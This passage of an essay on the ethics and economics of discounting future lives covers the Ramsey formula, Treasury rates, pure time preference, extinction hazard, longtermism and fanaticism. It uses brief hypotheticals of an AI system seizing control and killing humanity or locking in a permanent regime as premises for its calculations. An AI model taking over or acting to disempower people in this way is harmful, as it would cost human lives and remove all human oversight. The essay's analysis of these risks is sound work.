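Parfit's comparison of the two wars gives a good life in the year 3000 as much weight as one today. Economists usually give costs and benefits less weight the later they occur. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit worth £100 in fifty years counts for about £23 now. If we discounted lives the same way, people born in the distant future would hardly count, and the deaths of everyone alive could easily be a bigger loss than the absence of everyone who would have followed. Whether we should discount lives depends on why economists discount costs and benefits.

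### The Ramsey formula

The standard formula goes back to work by the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey in the 1920s:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the discount rate for extra consumption, meaning the goods and services people use. The other symbols are:

- δ (delta), the rate at which wellbeing itself loses weight the later it comes;
- *g*, the yearly growth in consumption per person;
- η (eta), which measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they get richer. If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much wellbeing from the extra pound.

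To derive the formula, suppose an extra pound adds *c*^(−η) to the wellbeing of someone who consumes *c*. If consumption grows at rate *g*, an extra pound in *t* years will add e^(−η*gt*) times as much wellbeing as an extra pound now. We also give later wellbeing less weight, so we multiply by e^(−δ*t*). The product is e^(−(δ + η*g*)*t*), so we discount the pound at δ + η*g* a year.

Suppose consumption per person grows by 2% a year and η is 1. In fifty years people will consume about 2.7 times as much as we do, so an extra pound will do them only 37% as much good. That is a sensible reason not to make sacrifices now just to make richer people even richer, but it is no reason to care less about whether they die. If an AI system kills a woman in 2076 who has 2.7 times our income, she doesn't lose 63% less than one of us would. She may well lose more, if the money has made her life better.

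The UK government's guidance on comparing the costs and benefits of public projects reflects this. The standard rate of 3.5% in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) combines 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growth. For effects on health and life, officials leave out the growth component and discount at 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise.

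In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), written for the Treasury, the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom recommend converting health into money, then discounting it like everything else. But they would let the monetary value of health rise over time, perhaps by about 2% a year, and at the old rates this leaves the answer much the same. On either method, it is a mistake to apply a headline rate to future lives without including the rising value.

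### Two reasons to discount wellbeing

Without the growth term, only δ is left, and economists have used δ for two different things. One is *pure time preference*, giving wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. The other is *extinction hazard*, the chance per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. Each reduces the weight of future wellbeing by a fixed percentage a year, so they look identical in a formula.

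Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used a δ of 0.1% a year, based entirely on the risk of extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, so Stern's method takes about 10% off the value of a life a hundred years away. If we learned that humanity was certain to survive, this discount would disappear, but someone with a pure time preference of 0.1% would still discount the life.

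HM Treasury describes its 1% for catastrophic risk as an allowance for things like natural disasters, plus a small premium because the benefits of projects tend to rise and fall with people's incomes. Officials don't mean it as an annual extinction hazard, which would imply a 63% chance of extinction within a century. According to Freeman and Groom, the figure was supposed to include existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of projects becoming obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". They would keep the 1% but justify it as a penalty for projects that bring the least benefit when people are poorest.

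### Future births against present deaths

To see how much depends on the rate, suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, that 130 million babies would be born every year for ever, and that each life counts as one, however long it is. Those births, discounted at rate *r*, have a present value of 130 million divided by *r*.

| Discount rate | Future births, discounted | Compared with 8.2 billion deaths now | Weight of a death in 50 years |
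| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.6 billion | Deaths count about three times as much | 9% |
| 3% | 4.3 billion | Deaths count almost twice as much | 23% |
| 1.5% | 8.7 billion | Births count slightly more | 48% |
| 0.1% | 130 billion | Births count about 16 times as much | 95% |

The two losses are equal when *r* is 130 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 1.6%. The deaths are the greater loss only at rates above that. If the discount rate is purely an extinction hazard, the 130 billion in the bottom row is the number of births to expect if humanity has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, and so lasts a thousand years on average. In that case, the figure doesn't undervalue anybody.

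The break-even discount rate is sensitive to whether births rise or fall. If births fell by 1% a year, the lost births would outweigh the deaths only at discount rates below about 0.6%. If births rose by 1% a year, the break-even rate would be about 2.6%, although neither trend could continue for ever.

How we measure lives makes less difference. Counting each life as one treats the death of a ninety-year-old as equal to a whole life that never begins, which is hard to defend. We could count life-years instead. If the population stays at 8.2 billion and the people alive today would otherwise die at an even pace over the next eighty years, the break-even rate is then about 2%.

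The discount rate also determines how much the distant future counts. At 3%, only about 2.5% of the discounted births come more than 125 years from now, so it hardly matters whether humanity would have lasted for two centuries or a million. At 0.1%, 88% of them come that late. Someone with a person-affecting view gives the lost births no weight at any rate, but still has to decide how much a later death counts.

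### Slow pathways look cheaper

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death in fifty years counts for about 23% of a death now. If an AI system takes over today but waits fifty years before killing 8.2 billion people, the discounted death toll is 1.9 billion. A famine that starts today and kills everyone at an even pace over ten years has a discounted toll of about 7 billion.

Someone who dies in fifty years instead of today gains fifty years of life, and a count of life-years already includes them. Discounting the deaths reduces their weight further, by an amount that doesn't depend on how long anyone lived. Many of the people an AI system killed in 2076 would not yet have been born in 2026. A woman of twenty among them would lose as much of her life as a woman of twenty who died today, but at a 3% discount rate her death counts for less than a quarter as much.

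Discounting future deaths could distort a government's priorities. Suppose it can remove either a 1% chance that everyone dies this year or a 2% chance that everyone dies in fifty years. The first choice prevents 82 million expected deaths and the second 164 million, but a discount rate of 3% a year reduces the 164 million to 37 million, so the government would remove the smaller risk. There may be good reasons to deal with the nearer risk first, since people will have decades to work on the later one and will know more about it by then. But those reasons would not apply if the later risk could only be prevented now.

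Economists also point out that money can earn interest. At 3%, £1 million invested today becomes about £4.4 million in fifty years, and the larger sum might save more lives. This is a good argument about when to spend money, but it doesn't make the later lives less important. It also fails if nobody can use the money after an AI system has taken control.

### The case against pure time preference

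The Ramsey formula includes a term for pure time preference, but Ramsey himself would have set it at zero. He thought that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

Parfit gives an example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood. If a child steps on it, it does not seem to matter whether this happens next week or in a hundred years. Nobody thinks an injury matters less the farther the child is from the person who left the glass, and it's not obvious why distance in time should be different. Even a small discount rate also has a very large effect over centuries. A king in 1526 who discounted wellbeing at 1% a year would have valued one of his subjects as much as about 145 people alive today. Parfit calculates that at 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in five hundred years.

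In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen consider the usual reasons for discounting, which are that predictions about the distant future are less reliable, our successors may be richer, and resources used now can't be invested. They accept that these can matter but argue that we should account for each directly, because none of them increases steadily with time. For example, a forecast that nuclear waste will still be dangerous in five hundred years may be more reliable than a forecast of next year's share prices.

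Stern took the same position on climate change, and HM Treasury cites him for it. Where a project's effects last more than fifty years, the Treasury asks officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference and to explain the difference as a transfer of wealth from the future to the present. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, went further in its response to the 2026 review and recommended a pure time preference of zero, arguing that any positive rate favours present generations in a way that is hard to justify morally.

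### The case for it

William Nordhaus, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, objected that people save and invest as if they cared a good deal more about the present than Stern's rate implies. He chose δ and η so that the formula matched the returns people get on investments, setting δ, the pure time preference, at 1.5% and η at 2. He also thought it presumptuous for an economist to overrule everyone else's preferences.

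One problem with inferring a discount rate from people's behaviour is that behaviour doesn't point to a single rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while macroeconomists typically use about 5%. At 33%, all future births would count for less than 400 million lives. Another problem is that someone who spends her savings early gives up her own later consumption, which doesn't show that she thinks she may do the same with other people's lives. The people who would lose out in the aftermath of extinction, if anyone would, have also never traded in any market.

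A better argument for pure time preference is that a rate at or near zero seems to require too much sacrifice from people today. Nordhaus imagined a flaw in the climate that would reduce consumption by 0.1% a year, starting two centuries from now and continuing forever. He found that, with Stern's values, it would be worth giving up 56% of one year's world consumption today to remove the flaw. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that in a simple model where investments return 4% a year, the same values imply that people should save 97.5% of everything they produce. Almost nobody thinks people today should live on the other 2.5% for the sake of descendants who will be richer than they are.

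But these results depend on η as well as δ. In Dasgupta's model, raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the required saving by half, to just under 49%, without changing how much later wellbeing counts. Parfit and Cowen add that if morality can't demand very great sacrifices from any generation, we should say so and limit the sacrifices, rather than pretend that later people matter less. Such a limit would still allow us to prevent extinction, as long as this cost much less than half of what people produce.

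The remaining argument is about partiality. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, so perhaps each generation may care more about itself and its children than about people in the distant future. This would be an *agent-relative* reason, one that depends on who is deciding. Parfit objected that special concern for our children doesn't keep weakening forever with each later generation, and that it doesn't excuse doing serious harm to strangers.

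Mogensen examines this idea in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* and calls it "discounting for kinship". He answers Parfit's objections, then raises several apparent limitations of the argument himself. For instance, a single country might have closer ties to its own future citizens than to foreigners alive today, so the argument would not simply favour the present. He finds that these limitations largely do not apply when the world as a whole decides about something like climate change. Preventing extinction would be a decision of that kind too.

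If Mogensen is right, people today may be permitted to put themselves first to some extent. This would affect what they ought to do, but it wouldn't make extinction a smaller loss from a neutral point of view, because people living in 2500 would have just as good a reason to put themselves first and discount the interests of people living today.

Economists also disagree about the rate of pure time preference. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting. Their most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the average was 1.1%. All three are below the break-even rate, so if nothing else reduced the weight of future lives, most of these economists would have to count the lost births as the larger loss, at least if they give any weight to people who are never born. They agreed more about the overall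 discount rate for consumption. The median was 2%, and more than nine in ten found some rate between 1% and 3% acceptable.

### The rates governments use

The UK government cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in November 2026. The University of York (2026) calls this the first significant update to the government's discounting rules in a quarter of a century. Ministers accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

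Only 0.5 percentage points of the 3% rate are pure time preference (δ). Freeman and Groom add 1.875 points for growth, using an η of 1.25 and growth of 1.5%, then subtract 0.5 points because the possibility of rare disasters gives society a reason to save. They round the resulting 1.875% up to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. The last percentage point is the penalty for ordinary projects that pay off least when people are poorest.

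In 2003, the White House budget office told agencies to discount the future effects of regulations at both 3% and 7% a year. It replaced these with a single rate of 2% in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to bring back the 2003 guidance. The 7% rate is an estimate of what private investments earn before tax, and the 3% rate is an estimate of how people trade present for future consumption, so neither measures how much less a later life matters.

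Officials could therefore get opposite answers from the same rulebook. If they applied the UK's 3% to our example, the deaths would count for almost twice as much as the lost births. At the 1.5% that the February 2026 guidance sets for health and life, the lost births would count for slightly more than the deaths. That guidance also lowers the health rate to 1.286% after thirty years and 1.071% after seventy-five. If we kept the last rate for ever, the lost births would count for about 10.3 billion lives. If we discounted only for pure time preference, at the Treasury's 0.5%, and extinction hazard, at Stern's 0.1%, they would count for almost 22 billion.

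Long-term discount rates decline because nobody knows what the right rate will be. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Over two hundred years, a benefit keeps about 14% of its value at 1% and almost none at 5%, so its expected weight is about 7%. This is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.35%, well below the 3% average of the two rates. The further ahead we look, the closer the equivalent rate gets to the lowest plausible rate.

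Freeman and Groom recommend a special discount rate of 1.5% for projects that protect society against severe disasters, such as preparing for pandemics. These projects help most when people have become much poorer and extra resources are worth more to them. This is a good argument for preventing a plague that would leave 80 million hungry survivors, but it doesn't carry over easily to extinction, because extinction leaves no survivors and the benefit of preventing it is that ordinary life continues.

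They also doubt that standard discount rates suit the largest and longest-term decisions. They want officials to analyse people's welfare directly for effects more than 125 years away. They also think "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping choices open, deal better with irreversible losses such as extinction. They are discussing the environment there, so they presumably mean the extinction of other species, but human extinction would be at least as irreversible.

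### How extinction hazard makes people impatient

People also have reason to be impatient because they might die before they can enjoy their savings. Growiec and Prettner ask whether one person's risk of dying has the same effect as the risk of everyone dying together. They write that "we had better not all die on the same day".

In their model, humanity has a constant chance *M* of going extinct in each period. If it survives, each person has a constant chance *m* of dying, whatever their age. People have no pure time preference. Someone who cares only about herself has no reason to care which of the two risks kills her, so she gives each period (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) times the weight of the one before. If *m* is 2.5% a year, which gives her about forty more years on average, and *M* is 0.1%, she discounts at about 2.6% a year.

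Now suppose she cares as much about her descendants as about herself. Let *b* be the birth rate, so that the family grows by a factor of (1 + *b*)(1 − *m*) in each period. The weight she gives each successive period is then (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*). If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors cancel and leave 1 − *M*. Her discount rate falls from 2.6% to 0.1%, because if she dies, someone else in the family will enjoy what she saved. The remaining 0.1% is the risk of extinction, which would kill her descendants too.

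The result holds for a planner who cares about the whole population, at least in the long run and if the population is constant. In genetic terms, the hedge is only partial, because a child carries only about half of each parent's genome. Growiec and Prettner also find that people's impatience comes from uncertainty about when extinction will happen. If everyone knew that humanity would end in 2100, extinction would give them no reason to discount 2099, though anything after 2100 would be worthless to them.

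If people came to believe that *M* was 2% instead of 0.1%, the woman who cares about her family would give a benefit thirty years away 55% of its full weight instead of 97%. She would have less reason to plant a forest or pay for research that takes decades. Growiec and Prettner conclude that she would also have less reason to pay for preventing extinction, because that also requires spending now for a later benefit. A greater danger therefore weakens the incentive to reduce it, and the drop in investment increases the danger further.

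They suggest this explains why societies do so little about catastrophic risks. But they also say politicians behave as if *M* were about zero, and a risk that people ignore can't make them impatient. Even for people who do think about the risk, the effect would be small. The median American in the survey by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, which is about 0.05% a year. Adding 0.05 percentage points to a discount rate of 5%, let alone 33%, would hardly change anyone's decisions. The effect would be much larger for people who expect AI to cause extinction within a decade or two.

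### When people can change the hazard

The model holds *M* fixed, but measures to prevent extinction are meant to lower it. Growiec and Prettner allow for this with one exception to their conclusion. If people believed that a measure would reduce the hazard, they could approve it and become more patient at the same time. This exception seems to cover almost every measure, since nobody would propose one that they expected to leave the risk of extinction unchanged.

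But part of the paradox remains. With a constant population, a constant annual hazard *M* and no pure time preference, humanity can expect to last 1/*M* years, which is a thousand years at 0.1% and fifty at 2%. The table shows how many expected years each of four measures would add.

| Measure | If the hazard is 0.1% a year | If the hazard is 2% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut this year's hazard by 0.05 percentage points | 0.5 | 0.025 |
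| Remove this year's hazard completely | 1 | 1 |
| Halve the hazard permanently | 1,000 | 50 |
| Lower the hazard permanently to 0.01% | 9,000 | 9,950 |

A small, one-off cut in risk is worth one-twentieth as much in the more dangerous world, because humanity will probably not last long enough to benefit much from it. This is the clearest case of the paradox, and it holds even though the measure works. Removing a whole year's risk is worth the same in both worlds, because the more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save. Only the last measure is worth more when the danger is greater.

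The paradox is weakest for selfish people. Take the woman with about forty years left who cares only about herself. Removing this year's hazard would add about two weeks to her expected life if the hazard were 0.1%, and about five months if it were 2%. Because she has only about forty years left anyway, a higher extinction hazard takes away less of the future she cares about, while there is much more risk to remove this year. A high rate of pure time preference has a similar effect. In economic models that discount future wellbeing, such as those by Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom on AI, we should therefore not assume that a greater danger weakens the case for reducing it.

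The paradox also depends on the danger being permanent. Suppose AI creates a 2% risk of extinction each year for twenty years, after which people have solved the problem and the risk falls to 0.1% a year. Removing the first year's risk would then add about 14 expected years, compared with one year if the 2% were permanent. If the temporary risk were 4% a year, removing the first year's risk would add about 19, so here a greater danger does give people a stronger reason to act. Whether the risk will ever fall therefore matters more than how high it is now. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that if it stays high, the accumulating risk leaves much less future to save than longtermists suppose.

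## The argument that the long-run future outweighs everything else

If later lives count as much as ours and humanity could last for a very long time, the people who would have lived after an extinction might outnumber its victims by a million to one. *Longtermists* think this should strongly influence what we do now. Few of them believe that nothing except the distant future matters, though critics often take them to mean that.

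### Two claims about the distant future

Someone who believed that only the distant future mattered would think the deaths of 8.2 billion people were bad only because of what they prevented later. Someone else could believe that the deaths would be terrible in themselves, but that the future is so much larger that it nearly always determines which choice is best. A couple choosing between jobs in two cities might think about money in this second way. They care what the removal van costs, but they will base their choice on thirty years of salary.

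In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a claim of the second kind. They take "the far future" to mean everything after some distant date, such as a century from now. The version of *strong longtermism* that concerns value is the claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They add that this is only a comparison, and they don't think the good we can do in the near future is small in absolute terms.

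Their earlier wording encouraged the misunderstanding. The abstract of their 2019 version, quoted in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, said that when making decisions "we can often simply ignore shorter-run effects". A critic in *against longtermism* took this as advice to ignore the effects of our actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill changed the definition in 2021, according to *New Global Priorities Institute working papers*.

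The two beliefs usually support the same choice. They differ when two options are equally good for the far future, because then only the second belief gives us a reason to save people who are alive now.

### The steps of the argument

The argument for strong longtermism has three main steps:

1. People who live in the future count as much as people alive now.
2. There could be an enormous number of them.
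3. We can affect whether they exist.

The first step excludes pure time preference, which means valuing welfare less just because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate of it would defeat their argument. To get from this step to the importance of preventing extinction, we also have to assume that future people's lives would be good and that it is a loss if those people are never born. Person-affecting views deny the second assumption.

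Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with the energy that stars give off unused. He supposes that our supercluster of galaxies contains 10^13 stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros), and that computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once, so each century of delay in settling it would prevent about 10^38 lives. For readers who would rather not assume that computers can have minds, he also imagines 10 billion biological humans around each star. Each second of delay would still prevent more than ten trillion lives.

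Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument may seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If we could use them for one billion, arriving ten million years late would lose 1% of their total value, the same expected loss as from an extra percentage point of extinction risk. He therefore says that reducing the risk by one point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. People with person-affecting views would have to weigh safety against speed, because people alive today might die of old age while waiting for technology that could have saved them.

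The philosopher Nick Beckstead gave a more general version of the argument in 2013. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) quotes his premises that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that if so, the expected value of the future is "astronomically great". He concludes that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory, which includes how good the future is as well as whether it happens.

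The third step is not obvious, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the idea of a *persistent state*, a condition of the world that will probably last an extremely long time once it begins. Extinction is the clearest example, since humans would almost certainly never evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill think humanity's survival is another. If we can change the chance of ending up in one state rather than the other, the effect of our actions doesn't fade.

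### How many people there could be

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many people a nuclear war could prevent from being born. He assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years and another ten million years of humanity, which he thought was roughly typical of a successful species. He arrived at about 500 trillion people. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for a billion years and support at least a billion people at a time. His assumptions give 10^16 lives, twenty times Sagan's figure.

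Settling space or creating digital minds would raise the total much further. Greaves and MacAskill use six scenarios from a report by Toby Newberry:

| Where civilisation lives | How long it lasts | Lives per century | Future lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 1 million years | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 1 million years | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10^19 | 10^27 |
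| Solar System, with digital minds | 1 billion years | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10^34 | 10^45 |

Bostrom's figures are higher. According to Tarsney and Thomas, his 2013 paper estimates that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10^32 lives of a century each, or 10^52 if people lived as simulations. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he reached 10^58 by assuming that our descendants would run simulated minds on the energy of every star their probes could reach.

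Sagan's estimate assumes only that people keep living much as they do now, whereas the estimate of 10^58 depends on machines that nobody knows how to build and minds that might not be conscious. It also depends on counting those minds as a continuation of humanity, just as Greaves and MacAskill count any descendants of similar moral status as human.

These figures are possible totals, not forecasts. To calculate the expected number of future lives, we multiply each possible total by its probability and add the results, so the largest totals dominate. Suppose we expect 10 billion lives a century for a million years, or 10^14 in total. A 50% chance of imminent extinction only halves that number, but even a 1% chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years makes it about a hundred times larger.

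Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24. They also consider a low estimate of 10^18 and a "restricted" one of 10^14, which assumes no digital minds and no life beyond Earth. Thornley, in *Summary*, also gets 10^14, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with 10 billion lives a century.

### Why the manner of death almost drops out

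In a 2013 paper, Bostrom multiplies the figure of 10^16 lives by a reduction in extinction risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. The result is 10^8, so a reduction that small would save 100 million lives in expectation.

By the same arithmetic, the pathways are almost equally bad. If people live about 100 years, 10^16 lives are 10^18 life-years. Killing everyone at once takes 328 billion life-years from the people alive, while an end to births takes none from them directly. But both prevent the same 10^18 future life-years, and 328 billion is about 0.00003% of that. Suppose we could remove either a 1% chance that everyone freely stops having children or a 0.99999% chance that an AI system massacres everyone. On the total view, we should remove the first.

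Counting the suffering hardly changes this. Even if each of the 41 billion life-years lived in a ten-year famine were as bad as a thousand ordinary years are good, the suffering would equal only about 0.004% of the value of the lost future.

Whether anyone survives, by contrast, matters enormously. If a plague killed 99% of people and humanity recovered, the 8.1 billion deaths would count for less than a 0.0001 percentage point rise in the risk of extinction, ignoring births lost during the recovery. Many people will take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong somewhere. Longtermists can reply that the deaths are still as bad as we thought, but that extinction would also cost us the long-run future, a loss so large that we find it hard to imagine.

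### What money could buy

To show that the third step holds in practice, Greaves and MacAskill compare projects for reducing risk with bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their estimates for three projects, in lives saved per $100, depend on how many future people they expect:

| Project | If 10^24 | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
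| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

If there will be 10^18 future people or more, every project does better than bednets. At 10^14, only AI safety does, and its figures have the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1% over the next century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They describe both assumptions as cautious but acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for them. If both the chance of catastrophe and the share prevented were 0.001%, the result at 10^14 would drop from 100 lives per $100 to 0.001, below bednets. They call that combination unreasonable but accept that others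 disagree.

Someone who sets aside space settlement and digital minds can still accept strong longtermism, but only by trusting a guess about how much spending on AI safety can achieve. That guess dates from 2021, when only one major foundation made AI risk a key focus. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument relies on this kind of neglect, and that they aren't sure it would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best projects for the long term.

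Spending meant to improve the distant future might also do harm by mistake. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity by force, without knowing that science would matter more. We may be overlooking something just as important. They reply that we can only act on what we know, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems right for research into whether a system does what its makers intend, but it is less clear for work that also makes AI systems more capable.

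### If the danger never falls

Bostrom's 10^16 lives exist only if humanity survives other dangers for a billion years. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by David Thorstad, includes those dangers in a simple model. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each century brings the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity gets the value of this century only if it survives it, which has a probability of 1 − *r*. It gets the value of the next only if it survives both, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

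*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, this comes to 4*v*, so the whole future is worth four centuries. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, and removing it is worth only one century. As with the yearly hazards discussed earlier, the gain doesn't depend on how high the risk was.

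In Bostrom's example, with a billion people alive at a time, *v* is about a billion lives. If the risk is 20% a century, reducing it by one millionth of one percentage point this century saves 50 lives in expectation (10^-8 × 5 billion), instead of 100 million. Saving 100 million would require a future risk of only about one in ten million per century. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues more generally that correcting common errors makes the value of reducing these risks far lower than the leading estimates.

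The manner of death also matters again. With today's population and an extinction risk of 20% a century, killing everyone now would mean losing an expected five centuries or so of human life, or 4,100 billion life-years. The people alive now would lose 328 billion of these, which is 8% of the total instead of 0.00003%.

Two changes to the model help longtermists less than one might expect. The first is to make each century worth more than the last. If the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth still gains only half a century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut gains 4.5 centuries. The second change is to suppose that our actions reduce the risk in every future century, not just this one. Permanently cutting a 20% risk to 18% is then worth five-ninths of a century, and even a 90% cut is worth only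 45 centuries.

Longtermists reply more convincingly that the danger may be temporary. Many think we are living through what Sagan called a time of perils, after which people will have learned to control their most dangerous technologies. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for *N* centuries and much lower after that. The table shows how many centuries of life we gain by removing a tenth of this century's risk.

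| Risk per century afterwards | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. If the period lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, whatever we do now.

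Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that both conditions hold. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but say little about how that would reduce the risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer they gain less from further consumption, and so should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a device that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. Settlement would also offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence that had taken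 over the Earth, since it could probably defeat a colony on Mars easily.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage the other risks. This may be the most plausible way for both conditions to hold. If people build very capable systems they can trust, those systems could, for as long as they last, help guard against pathogens and other AI systems. That is a reason for hope, but it isn't evidence that the risk would fall to one in ten thousand, let alone one in ten million.

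Longtermists don't have to be confident that the risk of extinction will fall. Even a 1% chance that it drops to one in ten million per century after two dangerous centuries makes removing a tenth of this century's risk worth about 1,600 centuries. Uncertain discount rates work the same way, with the lowest plausible rate coming to dominate. The constant-risk model defeats the argument only if we are almost certain that the danger is permanent, which is hard to justify. But the longtermist is now relying on an unlikely outcome with huge value.

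### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people we could have saved will die. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it implies that we should always take such gambles when the possible gain is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible reasons their argument might fail.

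Their first reply is that refusing such gambles also has strange consequences, as Beckstead and Thomas have shown. Suppose someone can save the thousand lives for certain, and is repeatedly offered a gamble that reduces the chance of success by 1% of its current level but makes the number of lives saved ten times larger. Each offer seems well worth taking, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of success is one in a trillion. Anyone who refuses the final gamble must refuse some offer along the way, or else say that each gamble is better than the one before while the last is worse than the first. If they would refuse an offer however large the prize, then at some point no gain can make up for a very slight drop in probability. That is odd, though it isn't obviously worse than letting a thousand people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving far more.

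Their second reply is that society's chance of preventing a catastrophe is not so small. They estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so. Cyclists wear helmets against a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and few people would call that fanatical. A philanthropist who gives $10,000 might have only a one-in-ten-billion chance, so Greaves and MacAskill accept that the objection is more serious for individuals.

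The comparison with helmets is imperfect because a cyclist who avoids a fatal accident will almost certainly get to live the rest of her life, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe is only the first condition for an enormous future. For instance, Greaves and MacAskill say that their estimate of 10^18 lives could come from a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System. Combined with a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, that makes one in 100 trillion. People who think settling space is fairly likely don't have to rely on such tiny chances, unlike those who think it very unlikely but count it anyway because the numbers are so large.

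### If the future would be bad

So far we have assumed that future lives would be good. Suppose instead that their average value has a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being −2. The expected value of each life is then 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2, and with 10^16 lives, extinction would be far better than survival on the total view. Nobody knows these numbers, and a fairly small change in them would reverse the conclusion.

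Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living, because a civilisation able to settle galaxies could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. Such a civilisation probably could, but it might not want to. Greaves and MacAskill describe a scenario in which an authoritarian leader uses superintelligent AI to take over the world, then hands power to a system that shares his goals and never dies. The system might settle the stars with a vast workforce of digital minds and perhaps many human followers. If the digital minds can suffer and the system doesn't care, there could be more misery than in all of history so far.

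One response is that extinction is irreversible, whereas people who survive can learn more about whether the future is worth having. This is a good reason not to give up on humanity over a pessimistic guess. But the argument doesn't help if survival means living under a system that nobody can remove.

Greaves and MacAskill therefore also argue from cases where humanity survives. Civilisation might last for a very long time under one kind of AI system or another, and we can try to make it a better kind. That would matter even if the future were bad on balance, since it could make terrible lives less terrible. It would also matter on many views that see no loss in people never being born, though not on the narrowest person-affecting views. This makes strong longtermism much easier to defend. But someone who defends it this way can no longer assume that extinction is the worst outcome, and might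 even prefer extinction to permanent disempowerment if humans or digital minds would suffer enough.

### If value doesn't simply add up

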